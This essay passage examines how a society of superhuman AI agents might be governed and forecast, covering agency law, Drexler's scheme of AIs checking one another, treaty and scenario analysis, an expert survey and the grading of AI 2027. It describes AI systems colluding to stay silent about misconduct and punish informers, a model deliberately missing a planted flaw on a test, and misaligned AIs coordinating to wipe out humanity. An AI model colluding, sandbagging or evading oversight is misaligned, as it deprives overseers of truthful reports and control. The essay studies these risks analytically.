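Some experts worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and that legal systems already have ways to resolve these conflicts. This shows how the law could permit a shutdown, but not how a human court would enforce one against superhuman agents that objected.

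### Agents that work for people

A second link would be to have every agent act for a human. The agents would then negotiate treaties as lawyers do for clients, and would reject any that starved the people they represented. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies economic theory and the law on human agents to the problems of delegating work to AI. In human law, an agent owes its client loyalty and must properly handle conflicts of interest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that these duties are missing from current computer science.

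Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, even if it were perfectly loyal. Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve a treaty with ten million clauses. The owner can't read it all and asks for a summary, but the agent has to decide what to leave out. It may also have to ask about arrangements the owner has no concepts for, as an ant has none for mortgage law. This seems to me the hardest problem in controlling agents far more capable than humans, because training them to be more obedient wouldn't solve it.

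Loyalty to individuals also doesn't guarantee protection for everyone. The ten agents at the lake could each serve a human owner faithfully and still ruin the water supply. People too poor to have an agent would be unrepresented in the negotiations.

### Whether varied systems would collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI since the 1980s, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use very capable AI systems safely without fully trusting any of them. They could have one system propose a plan and reward others for finding faults in it. The systems could then deceive people only if they all cooperated. Drexler thought this would be difficult if the systems differed in training, knowledge and tasks, and if each handled separate problems instead of dealing with the same partners repeatedly.

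Suppose ten systems review a dangerous plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it to humans. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If they all run the same model and always behave alike, the chance is 70 per cent.

The abilities that might keep peace among superhuman agents would work against Drexler's plan. Agents that could read one another's code could tell which of them would stay silent about misconduct. If they could also make binding promises, they could reward silence and punish informers, even if they had only recently met. Humans could try to prevent this by keeping the systems separate and giving them no lasting memory. Members of a self-governing society, however, would deal with each other constantly and have long records of past behaviour. Drexler's argument may therefore hold for AI services that humans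 run but not for a self-governing society.

### A peaceful treaty over farmland

Suppose two alliances of agents, A and B, dispute a region with 100 units of fertile land. Ten million people live there and need 40 units to feed themselves. The agents want all of the land for solar panels. War would destroy expensive machinery, so they agree that A will take 60 units and B will take 40. Each alliance inspects the other's sites, and both keep to the agreement. It prevents a war between the agents but leaves the people with no land to grow food.

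| Added premise | Who relies on it | When it would save the people |
|---|---|---|
| Enough agents care about humans | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, Millidge | If those agents can secure 40 units |
| The rules require weaker parties' consent | Foresight Institute | If the agents count humans as parties |
| Humans have something worth buying | Salib and Goldstein | If trade is worth more than the land |
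| Agents serve human owners | Those who apply agency law to AI | If the farmers have agents and can instruct them |
| Some agents would expose a plot | Drexler | If humans could still act on the warning |

Drexler's premise helps least here, because the treaty needn't be secret. People could know about it and still be unable to stop it.

Property rights would do more, but might not protect everyone. If the farmers own the 40 units they need, the agents have to pay for them. A unit that earns 1 as farmland might earn 10 under solar panels, so most owners would be tempted to sell, and could afford to import food or move away. Labourers and tenants would lose their work and pay more for food. To protect them, the law would have to forbid the sale of some farmland or tax the agents to feed people, and the agents would have to obey it.

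A minority of friendly agents could help humans out of proportion to its size. In a footnote, Millidge suggests that AIs in a stalemate could divide the universe according to their relative power. Suppose friendly agents have a tenth of the power, and people need 40 of the 100 units of farmland. If the agreement covers only the farmland, the friendly agents get 10 units, enough to feed a quarter of the people. If it covers 1,000 equally valuable units, most of them in deserts and on asteroids, they get 100. They can take the 40 units of farmland that people need and another 60 elsewhere, and the other agents lose nothing by accepting desert in exchange for farmland.

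This works because humans need only a small part of what the agents are dividing, and the other agents don't particularly want that part. It would fail if the agents valued fertile land much more, or if the friendly agents had merged their goals with those of the other agents and the merged goal dropped human welfare, as the earlier alliance gave up paperclips.

If no agent cared about the people, they might have been better off while A and B were still rivals. A might have let them keep their 40 units in return for help against B, as great powers sometimes protect small allies. After the treaty, A no longer needs their help.

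## How to build and test scenarios across a capability gap

The treaty over farmland is a small scenario, meaning an account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions. Working through it is useful even if nobody believes A and B will ever sign such a treaty, because it exposes a hidden assumption, that peace among agents also protects people, and lets us compare remedies such as property rights and a friendly minority. A forecast instead gives the probability that something will happen, and people can later check it against events.

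### The cost of detail

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With twenty steps it is about 12 per cent. This is easy to overlook, because a detailed story often seems more plausible than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone.

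But the 35 per cent is the chance of the whole story, and its ending may be much more likely. If the story has war start because A misreads a radar signal, A could read the signal correctly and war could still start for another reason. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask for separate evidence at each stage of a catastrophe: how it starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why nobody recovers. Good evidence that a failure could start doesn't show that it would spread. A safeguard that blocks one stage protects only against the routes to catastrophe that include that stage.

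In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true but thinks it's worth working through specific ones, even if each is unlikely. "The agents will manage their conflicts somehow" is a fairly safe prediction, but it is too vague to help anyone decide which treaty or weapon to worry about.

### Three questions and eight combinations

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a society of superhuman agents, with no authority above them, would avoid internal failure for its first thirty years. Vingean uncertainty rules out predicting the agents' moves, but the analyst can still ask what their success would depend on. Three questions seem important:

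1. Can the agents verify one another? "Yes" means that an agent can tell from another's code whether it will keep an agreement.
2. Does attack beat defence? "Yes" means that whoever strikes first will probably win.
3. Can the agents keep their values stable? "Yes" means that an agent can tell from the code of a more capable successor whether it shares the agent's values. If the answer is no, the values might still last by luck.

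Scenarios can differ in whether agents can check each other's values, whether they can verify each other's promises, and whether attack beats defence. These three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations. An agent that can read all of another's values from its code can also read whether it means to keep a treaty, so the two combinations in which agents can check values but not promises are impossible. Agents may be able to verify promises but not values, because one promise is easier to check than a whole set of values.

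This depends on the definitions. If "stable" also covered values that lasted by luck, the analyst would have to keep all eight.

### Two of the societies in detail

In one scenario, the agents in a society can verify one another and check their successors, but attack beats defence. Two agents, A and B, each have weapons that would probably destroy the other in a surprise attack. They agree to hand control of these weapons to programs that both can read and that never fire first.

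Rewriting the programs takes months, and an agent that finishes early is vulnerable to one that hasn't started. So the two agents convert a tenth of their weapons at a time. By cheating at any stage, either can gain a lead of at most a tenth of its arsenal. If that lead is too small for a successful attack, both have reason to continue.

After ten stages, the programs control all the declared weapons. But if a surprise attack can succeed with 1 per cent of the old arsenal, one hidden factory defeats the treaty. The analyst defined verification only for code, and so now has a fourth question to answer, which is whether agents can hide a factory. Other agents might detect one by its heat or its purchases of material, so anyone who wanted this society to survive would have a reason to work on such detectors early.

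In another scenario, fifty agents can't verify one another or check their successors, but defence usually beats attack. Each agent holds a fortified settlement, so wars are rare even though the agents don't trust one another. They can even share a lake, because a meter on each pipe shows how much water an agent takes, regardless of its code.

To keep its defences up to date, each agent hands over to a more capable successor every month, with a 0.2 per cent chance that the successor's values differ. After thirty years and 360 upgrades, the chance that a settlement still has its original values is 0.998^360, or about 49 per cent. A forecast of peace would have been correct, but it would have missed that roughly half the settlements now belong to agents their founders would have opposed. The strong defences that prevented war also prevent anyone from removing these agents.

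We can use the same scenario to compare policies. If all fifty agents upgraded once a year instead of once a month, the chance of keeping the original values would rise to 94 per cent. But an agent that secretly upgraded faster would gain an advantage, and the others couldn't read its code to check. They could judge its ability from what it built, unless it hid that too.

### Attaching probabilities

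The analyst now assigns probabilities, all invented for illustration. There is a 60 per cent chance that the agents can verify one another and, if they can, a 50 per cent chance that they can also keep their values stable. There is a 40 per cent chance that attack beats defence, whatever the other answers are.

| Can agents verify one another? | Does attack beat defence? | Can they keep values stable? | Probability of this combination | Chance of avoiding failure |
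|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 18% | 90% |
| Yes | No | No | 18% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12% | 20% |
| No | No | Yes | Contradiction | |
| No | No | No | 24% | 30% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Contradiction | |
| No | Yes | No | 16% | 5% |

The 30 per cent for the fortified settlements reflects roughly even odds that they keep their values, reduced to allow for accidents. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a 42 per cent chance that the society avoids internal failure.

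To find out which question matters most, the analyst can suppose that each answer is known.

| Question | Society's chance if the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents verify one another? | 57% | 20% |
| Does attack beat defence? | 29% | 51% |
| Can they keep values stable? | 82% | 25% |

Learning whether the agents' values are stable would change the estimate most, partly because stable values would also mean that the agents can verify one another. But people choosing what to work on can rarely settle a question completely. If the aim is a modest improvement, verification is the best priority. Raising the chance of verification by ten percentage points improves the society's prospects by 3.7 points, while the same increase in the chance of stable values adds 3.0 and in the chance of defence adds 2.2.

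The guesses about what happens within each combination matter at least as much. If the fortified settlements had a 60 per cent chance of avoiding failure instead of 30, the overall figure would rise by 7 points, to 49 per cent.

### Other methods

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show at a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which conditions have to hold for a failure to occur | Causes that nobody thought of |
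| Agent-based simulation | What simple rules lead to when many agents interact | Whether superhuman agents would follow those rules |
| Language-model simulation | What present models do in a new situation | Whether much stronger models would do the same |
| Role-played exercise | Incentives and misunderstandings that planners missed | Moves that no player can think of |
| Historical analogy | That something has happened at least once | Whether its causes would be present among agents |
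| Expert survey | What specialists expect and where they disagree | Whether their expectations are accurate |
| Extrapolation from weaker models | How behaviour changes over the range tested | Whether the trend continues beyond it |

Clifton's fault tree comes close to being complete, but it covers only costly conflict.

In an agent-based simulation, a programmer gives many simple agents fixed rules and watches what they do together. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing, for example, residents move only if too few of their neighbours are like them, and neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even though every resident would have accepted a mixed one. But a superhuman agent that foresaw the results of its rules might choose different ones. Language models at least choose their own moves, though in the fishing and voting experiments those moves depended heavily on training and wording.

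In a role-playing exercise, people take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. A person playing a superhuman agent can adopt its incentives but can't match its ingenuity. Organisers can partly get around this by announcing what the agent has achieved instead of asking the person to work out how it would do it. They might tell the other players that an agent has got past their firewall, without explaining how, and ask what they do next. This tests whether the players could recover from an attack they can't imagine.

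Predictions based on historical analogies depend on the period chosen. Great powers fought one another often before 1945 and have hardly done so since. Someone who compares agents to eighteenth-century monarchies will predict frequent wars, while someone who compares them to nuclear powers will predict few.

Extrapolation has the advantage of using data from AI systems, but the trends in that data may not continue. Suppose that groups of models cooperate 20, 35, 50 and 65 per cent of the time over four successive generations. Three generations later, a straight line would reach 110 per cent, which is impossible. The trend must therefore change at some point, and the data don't show when. In the experiments on existing models, the trends for different developers' models also ran in opposite directions.

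Researchers could measure the effect of a capability gap directly, at least on a small scale. They could ask people or weak models to list what groups of stronger models might do in a new game, then run the game and count how often the lists included what happened. If the lists covered 90 per cent of outcomes for models one generation ahead, 75 per cent for two and 55 per cent for three, there would be little reason to trust a list for agents ten generations ahead.

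### A survey of 272 experts

The largest recent survey to cover multi-agent risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the 24 risks was multi-agent risk, which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures among AI systems. The experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk.

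Each expert estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was at least 5 per cent for all of them and above 10 per cent for five. Multi-agent risk was not among those five, so its average estimate was between about 5 and 10 per cent. It was also not among the five most severe risks assuming no new precautions were taken.

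The experts' comments show why multi-agent risk is hard to rank. One thought that multi-agent systems mainly worsen other risks, and that measures against those risks would also help here. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents and depend on them too heavily to switch them off. A third worried less about the sudden rise of a single powerful system than about many such systems coordinating faster than humans could intervene.

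Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts specialize in AI risk but have no track record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low, since a financial crash that caused $100 billion in losses could meet it without killing anyone.

The main difficulty in applying the survey to a society of superhuman agents is that it covered the years to 2030 and measured severity by harm to people and their institutions. A war that destroyed every agent but left humans unharmed would have rated very low on that scale.

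Surveys may be a better guide to where research is needed. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored areas of AI safety research by importance and tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. Specialists could consider this work worthwhile without expecting a disaster.

### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the few detailed scenarios about advanced AI with enough numbers to check. It describes AI progress month by month, from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried something similar in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that attempt remarkably accurate, but notes that he predicted American limits on chip exports for 2024, when they came in 2022, and expected a rise in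 AI propaganda that didn't happen.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best score on a test of repairing real software was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

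The 65 per cent depends on some debatable choices. It is an average over categories of prediction, whereas averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent. Seven of those predictions concern computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that subject to dominate. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at either 104 or 66 per cent of the expected pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the underlying model. The graders also marked the scenario down on how much AI speeds up AI research. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that the original estimate for early 2025 was too high, so some of that shortfall comes from a wrong starting point.

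AI 2027 placed the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the figure from one year's grades, the range becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their own median dates for fully automated coding were then 2029 and the early 2030s. But the later forecast by Lifland and colleagues expected a harder milestone, AI that could replace a whole research staff, probably during 2027.

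The grades are even weaker evidence of what superhuman agents would do. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, humans slow down and keep control. In the other, misaligned AIs from rival countries reach an agreement with each other and then wipe out humanity. Both endings get the same grade because they share the same predictions for 2025. A third ending in which the AIs destroyed each other would get that grade too.

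Some of the scenario's most important claims about 2025 can't be graded either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that benchmark scores and revenue are easy to check, but nobody can confirm that a model was aligned until something goes wrong. The grading is therefore good evidence about the speed of progress up to the end of 2025, and some evidence that the scenario's writers understand the AI industry. Their claims about how superhuman agents would treat one another still depend on the arguments for them.

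### Choosing a policy when the list is incomplete

People may have to prepare for a society of superhuman agents without knowing which scenario they are in. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out one approach, called robust decision making. The analyst looks for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one, and then searches for conditions in which that policy would fail.

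Suppose developers have a fixed budget for preventing war among agents. They can spend it on tools that let the agents inspect each other or on dispersing the agents to distant settlements, or they can split it evenly between the two. The table gives made-up probabilities of avoiding war under each option.

| Future | Inspection | Dispersal | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can verify one another, defence wins | 90% | 70% | 80% |
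| Agents can verify one another, attack wins | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Agents can't verify one another, defence wins | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Agents can't verify one another, attack wins | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Splitting the budget is not the best policy in any of these futures, but it is at most 10 points worse than the best, whereas inspection can be 40 points worse and dispersal 30. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall is called minimising the maximum regret.

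The developers could also decide in advance what would make them change course. For early warning, they might plant a hidden flaw in one model every month and see whether other models can find it by reading the code. Suppose repeated misses are 80 per cent likely if superhuman agents will be unable to verify one another, and 20 per cent likely if they will be able to. If the developers start with a 60 per cent estimate that verification will work, they should lower it to 27 per cent after repeated misses and raise it to 86 per cent after a good record. If attack still has a 40 per cent chance of beating defence, repeated misses would make dispersal the best policy, and a good record would make inspection the best.

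Warning signs help only if there is still time to switch approaches, which is a reason not to spend the whole budget at once. They can also mislead, because a model that recognised the test might miss the flaw on purpose, and success with present models may not carry over to much more capable ones.

The future might also be one that nobody listed, and people tend to underestimate that possibility. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major branches, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

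The analyst with the eight combinations could set aside 20 per cent of the probability for unlisted futures. Nobody knows how a society would do in those, so its chance of avoiding failure there could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall estimate then changes from 42 per cent to a range of 34 to 54 per cent. The 20 per cent is a guess, but the analyst could improve it by testing how often such lists miss what stronger models do.

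### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics object that all these probabilities are made up, and that doing arithmetic with them makes them seem more reliable than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a probability on human extinction, and say that even the gap between AI capability and human control has no agreed measure.

A single bad guess can ruin a careful model. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress. According to the review, she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent a year compounds to about a fourfold improvement, and 200 per cent to more than two hundredfold.

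The eight-way example is just as sensitive to its inputs. A pessimist might give verification a 30 per cent chance of working, attack a 60 per cent chance of beating defence, and stable values a 30 per cent chance if verification works. An optimist might choose 90, 20 and 80 per cent. With the rest of the table unchanged, the society's chance of avoiding failure is 23 per cent for the pessimist and 71 per cent for the optimist, and nobody has evidence that would settle which of them is right.

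One response is to use imprecise probabilities, a theory that the statistician Peter Walley developed in a 1991 book. The analyst gives the whole range that the evidence allows instead of a single number. Someone who finds both the pessimist and the optimist reasonable would say that the chance of avoiding failure is between 23 and 71 per cent. This range is less informative than 42 per cent, but it better reflects how little anyone knows. The analyst must still use judgement to set the ends of the range, though a choice between policies may not depend on their exact values.

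In the budget example, splitting the money gives the best chance of avoiding war whenever the probability of verification is between about 42 and 69 per cent. An analyst who can only place it between 45 and 65 per cent therefore needs no more precision to choose the split. If the analyst's range is 30 to 90 per cent, no policy is best throughout, and the analyst has to use another criterion, such as minimizing the maximum regret.

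The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can lead people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose one bet pays 15 if agents can verify one another and loses 10 if they can't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain 5. But if the probability that agents can verify one another is 30 per cent, the first bet loses money on average, and if it is 90 per cent, the second does. An analyst with a range of 30 to 90 per cent could therefore justify refusing each bet in turn.

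Defenders reply that the analyst should judge the two bets, inspection and dispersal, together. That is harder when the decisions are made years apart or by different people. One committee might reject inspection because superhuman agents may be impossible to read, another might reject dispersal because the agents may be easy to read, and the society would end up with neither.
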